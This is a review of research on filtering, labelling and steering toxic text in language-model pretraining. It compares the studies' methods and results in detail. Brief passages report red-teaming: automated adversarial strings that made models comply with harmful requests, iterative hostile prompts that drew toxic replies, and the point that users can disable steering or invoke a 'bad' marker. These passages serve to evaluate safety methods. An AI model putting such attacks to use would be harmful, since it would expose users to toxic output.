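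Other filters have similar problems. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 automated filters for language, quality and toxicity, and 13 were more likely to remove African-American English than White-aligned English. They also counted 447,032 documents in the dialect in C4 without the word list and 280,604 with it, so the list removed 37% of them, compared with 8% of all documents. These counts include many errors. Native speakers who checked samples found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of rappers. Of the texts that contained the dialect and passed the word list, the native speakers considered 29% inappropriate for a model to generate. Keeping more such text would not automatically help a model learn how people speak.

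The threshold also affects how unequally a filter treats different groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of the web and counted how many mentions of known people each one removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A classifier used for Dolma, another open corpus, removed 0.9% and 0.3%. Perspective with a threshold of 0.8 removed almost equal shares, 0.13% and 0.11%. This fits a warning by Welbl and colleagues that Jigsaw had concentrated on reducing bias at high scores, and that low thresholds might undo this work. The choice of threshold may therefore explain some of the unequal effect in 2021. The evidence is thin, though, because 0.13% is only about 29 mentions of Western women per sample.

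Unequal removal isn't always a mistake either. In the same data, pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters and word lists removed, and many developers do want to exclude sexual content. Someone has to read the text to tell which removals are justified. Two linguistics students did this for *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), and they would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that four common filters had flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate on ordinary web text, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed.

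The DeepMind experiment is especially exposed to such errors because Perspective both filtered the training data and graded the models. If Perspective misclassifies a dialect as insulting, the filter removes text in that dialect, and the model then gets a better toxicity score for not producing it. Hartmann and colleagues, who cite the study as an example of this kind of filtering, report that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, and that a later version classified 49% fewer of the RealToxicityPrompts openings as toxic. The toxicity figures from 2021 can therefore be compared with each other but not with later ones. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on 31 December 2026, after which nobody outside the company will be able to run the same filter.

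## What models lose when toxic text is removed, and gain when it is added

The DeepMind experiment judged filtered models mainly by how well they predict text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models also get worse at answering questions, and found a small but steady decline. In 2025, a group at Harvard added posts from an abusive web forum to clean training data and found that the resulting model was easier to make inoffensive afterwards. If that holds in general, a toxicity filter lowers quality somewhat and also makes the developer's later safety work harder.

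### Question answering after a toxicity filter

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age, sources and filtering of the training text. For the toxicity experiments, they scored C4 with Perspective, deleted everything above a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest for the same number of steps. They then fine-tuned each model on one question-answering dataset and tested it on 27, including that one, with topics ranging from Wikipedia trivia to school science and common sense. Every model got the same fine-tuning, so any systematic difference in the scores comes from pretraining.

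Longpre and colleagues used higher thresholds than DeepMind, from 0.95 down to 0.3 compared with 0.2 to 0.05. But their filter at 0.5 removed 24% of the data, whereas only 0.6% of the documents in DeepMind's copy of C4 scored that high. The word list, which had already been applied to DeepMind's copy, probably explains much of the gap. Longpre and colleagues started from a version of C4 without it, and when they applied the list as a separate filter, it removed 21% of their data. Dodge and colleagues reported the same share for tokens but only 8% for documents, so the percentages from Longpre and colleagues probably measure the amount of text. Longpre and colleagues were therefore measuring the effect of removing material that even DeepMind's "unfiltered" model had never seen.

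The table shows percentage changes relative to the model trained on all of C4. Toxicity recognition is the average over four tests of how well a model spots hateful or offensive text after fine-tuning for the task. Toxic output is the average of three measures of how often a model without fine-tuning writes text that Perspective scores at 0.5 or more.

| Filter | Data kept | Question answering | Toxicity recognition | Toxic output |
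|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxicity above 0.95 removed | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| toxicity above 0.9 removed | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| toxicity above 0.7 removed | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| toxicity above 0.5 removed | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| toxicity above 0.3 removed | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| least toxic text removed | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| lowest-quality text removed, mild | 91% | +2.5 | −0.1 | +7.3 |
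| lowest-quality text removed, strict | 46% | +0.7 | +1.8 | +9.6 |

Apart from the mildest filter, which had little effect, each 10% cut in toxic output came with a loss of roughly 0.5% in question answering. That loss never jumped suddenly, as it did in DeepMind's last step. Toxicity recognition fell sharply with the strictest filter, mostly because of two of the four tests, both made up of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. The strictest filter also lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 85% to 55% after a toxic opening, and from 42% to 20% after a harmless one.

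These results come from single training runs and are noisy. In a parallel experiment on the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 sources, removing the 1% of text that came from social sources such as chat logs and subtitles raised the average question-answering score by 0.4. But scores fell by 3.7 on questions drawn from the web and rose by 3.5 on deliberately altered questions. Average changes of half a percent are therefore weak evidence, and results for a single subject are weaker still. The decline across all five toxicity thresholds is harder to attribute to chance, because performance fell with each stricter filter.

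The result would be difficult to check because Longpre and colleagues could not release the models or the code. The conference version (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024) also gives two different figures for the filter that kept 76% of the data, −2.7 in the main table and −2.1 in the appendix.

### Whether the smaller corpus explains the decline

Longpre and colleagues warn that the decline may come simply from having less training data. Each model trained on about 185 billion tokens. C4 without the word list has about 198 billion, so the unfiltered model trained on most of its text once. The strictest toxicity filter left 61% of the text, so that model went through its data about one and a half times. This is modest repetition, but the experiment has no control model trained on a random 61% of C4.

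The quality filter partly substitutes for that control. It uses the same classifier as Google's GLaM and PaLM models, which gives better scores to documents that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the worst-scoring 9% of the text improved question answering by 2.5%, and a model trained after the filter had removed more than half of C4 still did slightly better than one trained on all of it. A smaller corpus can evidently produce a better model at this scale, although *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* casts doubt on this for very large training runs. The gain shrank as the filter became stricter, so losing text may still have hurt the model, with the higher quality of the remaining text making up for it.

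In the Pile, too, a toxicity filter is likely to remove some of the most useful text. Deleting the Pile's books, 7% of the corpus, lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7%, as much as the strictest toxicity filter did on C4. Deleting all its code and mathematics, 19% of the corpus, lowered it by only 0.1%. Books are also by far the most toxic part of the Pile, with an average toxicity score 3.5 times that of the whole corpus. These results partly fit the earlier suspicion that DeepMind's filters deleted fiction, but the model trained without books did no worse on questions about books.

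Useful text and toxic text also overlap on the web. Documents in C4 with high toxicity scores had somewhat better quality scores than average, which may be why the quality filter increased toxic output. But when Longpre and colleagues removed the highest-quality text instead, toxic output also rose, by 9.7%, so the overlap can't be the whole explanation.

### Removing the least toxic text

The inverse toxicity filter deletes documents that score below 0.06, the least toxic 8% of the data. The resulting model answered questions 1.7% better than the unfiltered one and recognised toxic text better than any other model in the toxicity experiments. Longpre and colleagues recommend such filters to developers who need a model for content moderation.

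The inverse filter barely raised the share of toxic text the model read, so that is unlikely to explain the improvement. If 24% of the corpus scores above 0.5 for toxicity, removing the least toxic 8% raises that share to only 26%. Either the deleted text was unhelpful for reasons unrelated to toxicity, or part of the gain is luck. Longpre and colleagues report the unfiltered C4 model twice, once beside the toxicity filters and once beside the quality filters, and its score on one recognition test is 91.2 in the first case and 93.1 in the second. The model trained with the inverse filter scores 93.2 on that test, 2 points above the first baseline but only 0.1 above the second. On another test it beats both baselines, but the model trained with the strictest quality filter scores higher still.

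The forward filters are stronger evidence that models learn to recognise toxicity from toxic text, since recognition got worse each time the filters removed more of it. The DeepMind team had seen the same with their strictest filter. Longpre and colleagues infer that pretraining should aim for a model that recognises toxicity, because developers have other ways to stop it from producing toxic text. They did not test whether those methods work better on a model that has read toxic text.

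### Why a model might need bad examples

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that models can gain from toxic training text. The reason involves activations, the long lists of numbers a network computes while it reads a text. A property of the text, such as its topic or its rudeness, often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Moving the activations along that direction makes the property stronger or weaker in what the model writes.

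A network represents more properties, or features, than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j other than i,

where v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all others. It is 1 if it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way.

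Suppose the toxicity direction has an entanglement of 0.8 because it overlaps with the direction for, say, informal speech. A developer who pushes the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along that direction, and the model gets worse at informal speech. With an entanglement of 0.3, the side effect would be less than half as large. Li and colleagues suspect that a model trained on a clean corpus sees too little toxic text to give toxicity its own direction, so toxicity shares one with more common features and suppressing it damages them.

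Some overlap is unavoidable. With N features in M dimensions, the most entangled feature must have an entanglement of at least

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)].

Li and colleagues tested the link between rarity and entanglement in a tiny four-dimensional transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on data from three simple generators, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own way. This gives 12 features, for which the formula sets the minimum entanglement at 0.43. They made one generator rarer than the other two and trained ten networks at each level of rarity. When the generator was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8.

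This result supports the first step of the argument, though in a network with hardly any room to represent features separately. Even the features that are not rare overlap a lot, with an average of 0.8. More data brought the rare features' overlap level with that of the others, and the toy experiment gives no reason to expect more than that for toxicity.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

For the full-size test, Li and colleagues used the design of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version trained on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of clean text from C4. To these they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestrained abuse, until the posts made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture. The toxic posts did not replace any clean text, but the models with more 4chan data trained on more text overall.

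General ability barely changed, and even a good deal of 4chan did it no obvious harm. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan, 32.1% with 10%, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that moderate amounts may help by adding variety. But guessing gets 25%, so these models could do very little of the test, and a rise of 1.6 points is weak evidence of a benefit. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52% throughout.

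Toxicity recognition improved as 4chan's share of the training data grew. Li and colleagues measured this with ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, some hateful and some harmless. They also looked for better recognition inside the models by training probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to tell toxic from harmless statements. Each probe used the activations of a single attention head, one of the many small units that combine information from different words. Average probe accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model with 25% 4chan than in the clean model (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More heads also reached very high accuracy, which mattered more for what followed.

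A probe's accuracy measures how easily one can read toxicity from the activations, not how much the toxicity direction overlaps with others. The entanglement of toxicity in the actual language models is therefore still an inference from the toy network.

### Steering the models afterwards

The main experiment used inference-time intervention, which changes a model's activations while it generates text but not its parameters. Li and colleagues selected 30 attention heads and shifted their activations away from the toxic side of the probe's direction at every step, with weak, medium or strong intensity. They compared this method with a written instruction to be respectful, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

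In the table, toxicity is Perspective's rating of the models' continuations on a scale from 0 to 100. Loss is measured on general web text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
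| weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With every treatment in the table, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Under steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan data was the least toxic. Toxicity was higher with larger shares of 4chan data, but still lower than that of the steered clean model.

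Comparing rows is not quite fair, because the same steering strength reduces quality by different amounts in the two models. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.28 nats in the clean model and by 0.61 in the 4chan model, whose perplexity almost doubled, from 14 to 25. The entanglement argument predicts the opposite, that the 4chan model should lose less quality. Perhaps the same setting moves the 4chan model's activations further because they separate toxic from harmless text more widely, but Li and colleagues do not test this.

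A better comparison is the loss at which each model reaches a given level of toxicity. On ToxiGen the 4chan model does much better. Weak steering brought its toxicity down to 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model got down only to 19.8, at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts the advantage is smaller. The 4chan model reached about 20 at a loss of 2.65, which is 0.07 nats lower than the clean model's 2.72. With stronger steering the advantage disappears, since the 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model 13.3 at 2.88. The 4chan model can reach lower toxicity than that, but only at a loss where its general ability is much worse.

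The DPO result is arguably more important than the steering results, because developers train chat assistants with methods of this kind. DPO barely reduced the clean model's toxicity. When 10% of the pretraining data was 4chan, DPO cut the RealToxicityPrompts score to less than half the clean model's, with 0.02 nats of extra loss. Adding 4chan data improved the results of supervised fine-tuning by only about two points on either test, which would be easy to miss in practice.

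Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance, and the 4chan model's lower rate came with the large rise in its loss. These results provide little evidence that toxic training data protects against attacks.

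### Whether filtering is counterproductive

Li and colleagues show that adding toxic text can make later detoxification easier, in one small model and with one source of toxic text. Most developers instead have to decide how much to delete from ordinary web text, where insults are mixed with everything else. The word list had already removed the most obviously offensive pages from C4, so the experiment compares a filtered corpus with a filtered corpus plus concentrated toxic text. It doesn't include a model trained on the unfiltered web.

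4chan differs from C4 in style as well as toxicity. Its posts are short, informal and conversational, and text from any forum might have taught the model something C4 lacked. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, ran an experiment that separates the two explanations. They took a nearly finished OLMo 1B model, whose developers had filtered its data for toxicity, and replaced about 5% of the last 4 billion training tokens with Reddit documents that had failed the filter. Training on these documents made the model better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, as measured by a probe. A control model given only the harmless sentences from Reddit became better at predicting Reddit text but no better at recognising toxicity, so the toxic content itself evidently helped.

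The same study found a way to get the benefit with much less of the harm. Wang and colleagues kept the toxic sentences in the training text but left them out of the loss, so the model learned to predict the text that followed them but not the toxic words. This model recognised toxicity even better than one trained on the toxic text in the usual way, and its own output was far less toxic. Perplexity on ordinary text was 10.82 or 10.83 whichever method they used. Developers may therefore be able to train a base model to recognise insults without also training it to write them. Wang and colleagues did not test whether such a model is also easier to steer, so that question is still open.

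But leaving words out of the loss can make a model's answers less accurate. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on facts about fictional authors and masked the authors' names. The model then used the names in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after ordinary training, but it also answered fewer questions fully correctly (21%, compared with 28%).

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) provide a second piece of evidence in *Safety Pretraining*. They rated web text for safety, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it, and trained them all to refuse harmful requests. At first, nearly all the models refused nearly every harmful request. They then trained the models a little more on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals. Afterwards, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests,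 and the one pretrained only on the safest text with 43.8%.

Maini and colleagues then put the harmful material back in other forms. Adding documents that a language model had rewritten to explain why their content was harmful lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests brought it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons brought it to 20.0%. These figures suggest that a model handles harmful requests worse if it has not been trained on text about the subject, but not that it needs the original, abusive text. Most of the improvement came from adding new material about how to respond. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well improved a model's behaviour more than deleting discussions of AI systems that behave badly, though especially harmful examples may still need to be filtered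 out.

None of these studies repeats the 4chan experiment in a larger model, and better steering could change its outcome. Li and colleagues steered the activations at every step, whether or not the text was becoming toxic. *GAPS* (2026) describes a method that intervenes only when the context requires it. On Gemma-3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, this method preserved considerably more of the MMLU score than constant steering did at the same level of toxicity. On a smaller model from the Qwen family, all the methods did about equally well. If steering reduces general performance less, a model that is easier to steer has less of an advantage.

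Anyone with a copy of the model can also switch steering off, as they can an output filter. Without steering, the model scores 46 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31 for the clean model. DPO changes the model's parameters, so users can't switch it off, but further training may undo it.

Toxicity may be a special case. *Deep Ignorance* asks why filtering seems to give lasting protection against dangerous scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. One plausible answer is that a model can learn the common words and hostile intention needed for an insult from almost any large body of text, whereas the steps for making a pathogen more dangerous are facts it has to learn from some source. The claim that filtered models are harder to train afterwards may not apply to knowledge either, since Rathi and Radford report a contrary result when they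 trained models to refuse medical questions.

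## Five ways to use preference scores during pretraining, 2023

Wang and colleagues let a model read toxic sentences without training it to write them. Korbak and colleagues had pursued the same aim in 2023, when they compared five ways of using preference scores during pretraining, including filtering. Conditional training, which labels every sentence as good or bad, worked best. It cut toxic output by more than 90% and left the model about as capable as an ordinary one on language tests, though not on programming problems.

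### Three kinds of undesirable text

All the models had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. According to the scaling laws of the time, that is the best amount of text for a model of this size on a fixed computing budget. Both numbers are very small by current standards.

The toxicity and private-data experiments used 1.95 million documents from the Pile. Detoxify, an open classifier, gave each sentence a probability of being toxic, and the preference score was the negative of that probability. Korbak and colleagues scored sentences rather than whole documents because Detoxify was trained on short comments.

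For private data, software counted email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and similar patterns, as well as every name of a person, place or organisation. The score was minus the number of these detections per character, so an ordinary news report scored badly even if it contained nothing private.

The third experiment used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub, scored line by line for violations of the PEP8 style guide.

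### One good and one bad sentence under each method

Suppose two training sentences, "Thanks for the map" and "You are an idiot", have toxicity probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.9, so their preference scores R are −0.0002 and −0.9. When training reaches the last word of each sentence, the model gives that word a probability of 0.2.

Ordinary pretraining maximises

Σ ln p(s | earlier text)

over all sentences s. Both last words contribute ln 0.2, or −1.61, and training makes both more likely. To see how hard it pushes, recall that a network computes a raw score for every possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. The slope of ln p with respect to the token's raw score is 1 − p, so each of the two words gets a push of +0.8.

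Filtering uses the same formula but sets the term for deleted documents to zero, so an insult in its own document has no effect on training. If the insult and the harmless sentence form one document, their average toxicity is 0.45 and the filter deletes both. In the toxicity experiment, the filter deleted documents with an average above 0.00078. In an online discussion of the paper, Korbak and colleagues explained that filtering kept the best-scoring 25% of the data, so the model trained on it about four times.

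Conditional training puts a marker before each sentence and maximises

Σ ln p(marker, s | earlier text).

The model learns "map" after a good marker and "idiot" after a bad one, with the full push of +0.8 in both cases. It also learns to predict the markers themselves. To generate text, the developer starts with the good marker and blocks the bad one. The toxicity threshold was so cautious that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good marker, so most sentences with a bad marker were harmless. In the other two experiments, a sentence or line counted as good if the software detected no problems in it.

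Unlikelihood training treats good sentences in the ordinary way but pushes the model away from bad ones. It maximises

Σ ln p(s | earlier text) over good sentences + α × Σ ln(1 − p(token)) over the tokens of bad sentences.

The slope of ln(1 − p) with respect to a token's logit is −p. With α = 1, the setting for toxicity, "idiot" has a probability of 0.2 and gets a push of −0.2. The formula applies to every token in the bad sentence, and the push is strongest on the most predictable ones. If the model gave "are" a probability of 0.9 after "You", that harmless word would get a push of −0.9.

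Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's contribution by a factor that depends on its score:

Σ exp(R(s)/β) × ln p(s | earlier text).

A model that learned this perfectly would match the reward-tilted distribution derived earlier. With β = 1, as in the toxicity experiment, the good sentence keeps nearly all its weight and the bad one keeps exp(−0.9), or 41%, of its weight. Training therefore still teaches the model to write "idiot", but less strongly.

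Advantage-weighted regression replaces the score with a surprise. A second output of the network, V, estimates at each token what score the sentence will get, and the difference R − V, the advantage, sets the weight:

α × Σ exp((R − V)/β) × ln p(token) − (1 − α) × Σ (V − R)².

The last term trains V to be accurate. If V is −0.02 at both words, with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the weights are 1.02 for "map" and 0.41 for "idiot". If the network had already predicted the insult, with V at −0.8, the weight on "idiot" would be 0.90, so the model would be trained to complete the insult almost as if it were harmless.

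| Method | Push on "map" | Push on "idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary pretraining | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| filtering, separate documents | +0.80, about four times | 0 |
| conditional training | +0.80 after the good marker | +0.80 after the bad marker |
| unlikelihood | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| reward-weighted regression | +0.80 | +0.33 |
| advantage-weighted regression | +0.41 | +0.17 |

### How the study measured fidelity

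Korbak and colleagues measured quality mainly by the KL divergence from GPT-3, described at the start. For code, they replaced GPT-3 with Codex, an OpenAI programming model with 12 billion parameters. They tested the conditionally trained model with the good marker before each test text and each line of code, so the result describes the model as people would use it.

Korbak and colleagues admit that measuring KL divergence from GPT-3 favours conventionally trained models, though this bias may not matter much for ranking the methods. In earlier experiments, the results were very similar when GPT-3 was replaced with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. But KL divergence isn't an independent test here, because Korbak and colleagues also used it, together with the preference scores, to choose each method's settings.

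### What the five methods achieved

Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 texts with no prompt and averaged the texts' toxicity probabilities. The average was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditionally trained one, a drop of 92%. Detoxify was used both to label the training data and to score the outputs, so part of this drop could come from the model avoiding text that Detoxify wrongly classifies as toxic. The scores were still falling at the end of training for both the conditionally trained model and the one trained on filtered data.

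Conditional training also had the lowest KL divergence of the five methods in the toxicity experiment, which made it the best on both measures. For private data and code it was on the Pareto frontier but did not beat every other method on both. (The caption of the main results figure calls it strictly optimal for code as well, but the text reports that filtering produced tidier code.)

Filtering was the best or second-best method for reducing undesirable text in every experiment, but for private data and code it had the highest KL divergence of any method. The private-data result is not surprising, because the software counted names. The filter kept only documents with fewer than about one detection per 3,500 characters, and few news reports, biographies or histories contain so few names.

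Both kinds of reweighting reduced undesirable text only slightly and lost a good deal of quality. Much of the weak effect comes from the formula. A toxicity score is never below −1, so with β = 1 even the worst sentence keeps 37% of its weight, and a perfect learner would write at least 37% as many insults as before. For private data, reward-weighted regression used β = 10. A 50-character sentence with one phone number then keeps 99.8% of its weight, so the method hardly differs from ordinary training.

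The loss of quality may also be due to fewer parameter updates. In the toxicity experiment, both reweighted models trained in batches of 1,024, compared with 64 for the other methods, so they got a sixteenth as many updates for the same number of tokens. Korbak and colleagues had tuned batch size separately for each method, but the comparison still mixes the effect of reweighting with that of fewer updates.

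Unlikelihood worked well against toxicity but barely at all in the other two experiments. Its strong push against common words may be why the toxicity model did so badly on language tests. That model was still the hardest to get offensive replies from. InstructGPT wrote prompts meant to do this over ten rounds, building on the prompts that had worked best so far. The most effective prompt got replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model, 0.16 from the conditionally trained model and below 0.01 from the unlikelihood model. The attacks on every model kept improving with more rounds, so none of the methods made a model safe against a determined user.

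### Language tests and programming

Results on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, were much like those for KL divergence. The conditionally trained models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones in both the toxicity and the private-data experiments. The other methods reduced accuracy, especially in the toxicity experiment, except that unlikelihood matched ordinary training in the private-data experiment.

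GLUE is a collection of text classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on eight of these tasks, so the scores measure how useful the model's internal representations are rather than how well it writes.

| Method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, private-data models |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
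| conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Repeating the fine-tuning changed most of these averages by less than one point, so conditional training can't be distinguished from ordinary pretraining on this test. Filtering scored slightly lower. In the private-data column, the differences between nearly all the methods are within the noise. Reward-weighted regression's score of 58.2 is poor even for a small model, since a network with no pretraining scored 53.4.

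Conditional training lost its lead on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. All five methods were further behind ordinary pretraining there than on the language tests, although filtering caught up when it had enough attempts. The way Korbak and colleagues ran the test may have held the conditionally trained model back. In training, a marker preceded nearly every line of code. During HumanEval, they started with one good marker and blocked all further ones, so the model had to write programs in a format it had rarely seen.

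Conditional training also made the models' writing less varied. Korbak and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of the words in 2,048 samples, which is high when a model spreads its choices over many words. Filtering also reduced variety, but by less. Unlikelihood and the two kinds of reweighting left variety across samples about the same but made single samples more repetitive. None of these changes was severe. Some loss of variety is expected when the good marker stands for only the safest 5% of sentences.

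### Feedback from the start or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues trained models the ordinary way for the first 50% or 90% of training, then used the five methods for the rest. This imitated the usual order, in which preferences come in only after pretraining. Models that had conditional training from the start produced less undesirable text in all three experiments.

The paper gives three different lengths for the shorter run: 330 million tokens in one figure, 300 million in the description of the method, and "3.3B tokens" in the results, which would be the entire training budget. A tenth of the 3.32 billion budget is 332 million, so "3.3B" is almost certainly a slip for 330 million.

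With that correction, the private-data scores were 0.0013 for conditional training throughout, 0.0018 for the last half only and 0.0023 for the last tenth only. The paper describes conditional training from the start as two to three times as effective as using it for the last tenth, but these figures give a ratio of 1.8. The difference was larger under attack. The model trained with markers throughout needed ten rounds of hostile prompts to become as bad as a late-trained model was after one.

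The comparison doesn't show that early feedback is better than late feedback, because the models with early feedback also got more of it. The late runs were also at a disadvantage because adding two new markers to a finished vocabulary made the models worse for the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run. However, even a tenth of the training budget is far more than the 0.1% to 1.6% that developers typically used for fine-tuning at the time. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

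### Why labels can cost less than deletion

With a perfect classifier and a perfect learner, filtering and conditional training would produce the same text. The filtered model would match the distribution of acceptable text, and the labelled model would match it whenever it started from the good marker. The labelled model has also learned the rest:

p(x) = p(good) × p(x | good) + p(bad) × p(x | bad).

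If the model generates the marker itself, its output follows the original distribution, so labelling need not reduce fidelity to the training data.

In practice, a model uses the same parameters to compute the text after both markers, so what it learns about grammar, facts or reasoning from sentences marked bad is available when it writes after the good marker. The toxicity experiment is good evidence for this. The filtered model was trained on 25% of the data, and the good marker covered only about 5% of the sentences, yet the labelled model was closer to GPT-3 than the filtered model.

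The classifier's mistakes also do less damage with labelling, because a harmless sentence wrongly marked as bad stays in the training data. They can still affect what the model writes. If the classifier treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, a model prompted with the good marker will tend to avoid the subject, much like the filtered outputs in the example about female actors. Korbak and colleagues did not measure how labelling affected text by or about minority groups.

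The model still learns the bad content. When Korbak and colleagues prompted their models with the bad marker, the models tended to write toxic text. They had not compared how capable the models were in the two modes. A reader suggested deleting the bad marker from the vocabulary before releasing a model, and Korbak and colleagues replied that one could also block the corresponding direction in the model's activations. Either step would make the bad mode harder to reach, but the content would still be in the parameters. That may be acceptable for insults, which most people can produce without help, but it is a much more serious problem for instructions on making a weapon, which the model is not supposed to know.

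### Labels in larger models

Google soon tried such markers, generally called control tokens, in its large language model PaLM 2. Korbak and colleagues report that this gave good results on toxicity even though only a fraction of the pretraining data contained the tokens, but they give no figure for the effect on ability.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA did measure that effect in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), with models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. They trained on up to 150 million samples of 2,000 tokens each, or 300 billion tokens, about 90 times as much data as in the earlier study. They wrote the labels in plain English. Most samples with a Perspective score of 0.5 or more began with a sentence such as "This is a toxic post", and most samples below 0.1 with one such as "This is a non-toxic post". The remaining 65% had no label.

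For comparison, they trained models on filtered data. The filter removed the 4% of samples scoring 0.5 or more, and they replaced these with non-toxic ones, so these models had no less text to learn from. In the table, toxic output is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, and accuracy is the average over five benchmarks.

| Parameters | Toxic output: ordinary | Filtered | Labelled | Accuracy: ordinary | Filtered | Labelled |
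|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 48.2% | 48.5% | 48.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 54.4% | 54.5% | 53.7% |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 64.9% | 64.8% | 65.3% |

Labelling reduced toxic output far more than this mild filter did, and neither method had a consistent effect on accuracy. In the smallest model, labelling raised perplexity by 0.85%, which is less than 0.01 nats per token. An earlier method, which fine-tuned a model of the same size on harmless text the model had generated, raised perplexity by 9%.

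These accuracy figures come from the models without any label in the prompt, but the low toxicity depends on the non-toxic label. Without it, the labelled models' toxic output fell by only 5% to 13%. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested one text-writing task with and without the label, and the label did no harm. They acknowledge that anyone can use the toxic label to get toxic text on purpose.

Another comparison suggests that replacing the deleted text matters. A model trained without the most toxic 2.5% of documents, and with nothing added in their place, scored 1% lower on benchmark accuracy and 8% lower on detecting offensive text than a model trained on everything. The drop in detection is weak evidence, because detection scores in this study were often not far above 50, the score expected from guessing.

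### Whether labels themselves help or harm

Labels unrelated to toxicity can make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), models that saw each document's web address before its text learned up to 33% faster than ordinary models. Near the end of training, the researchers removed the addresses so that the models would also work without them. That step might have helped Korbak and colleagues' programming model, which had little practice with unmarked text.

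A model can also come to rely on its labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with text from artificial grammars, where the researchers knew each document's hidden structure. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring that structure from a short prompt without a label. With longer prompts, they did about as well as models trained without labels. This weakness could easily go unnoticed in average benchmark scores if the prompts contain many examples.

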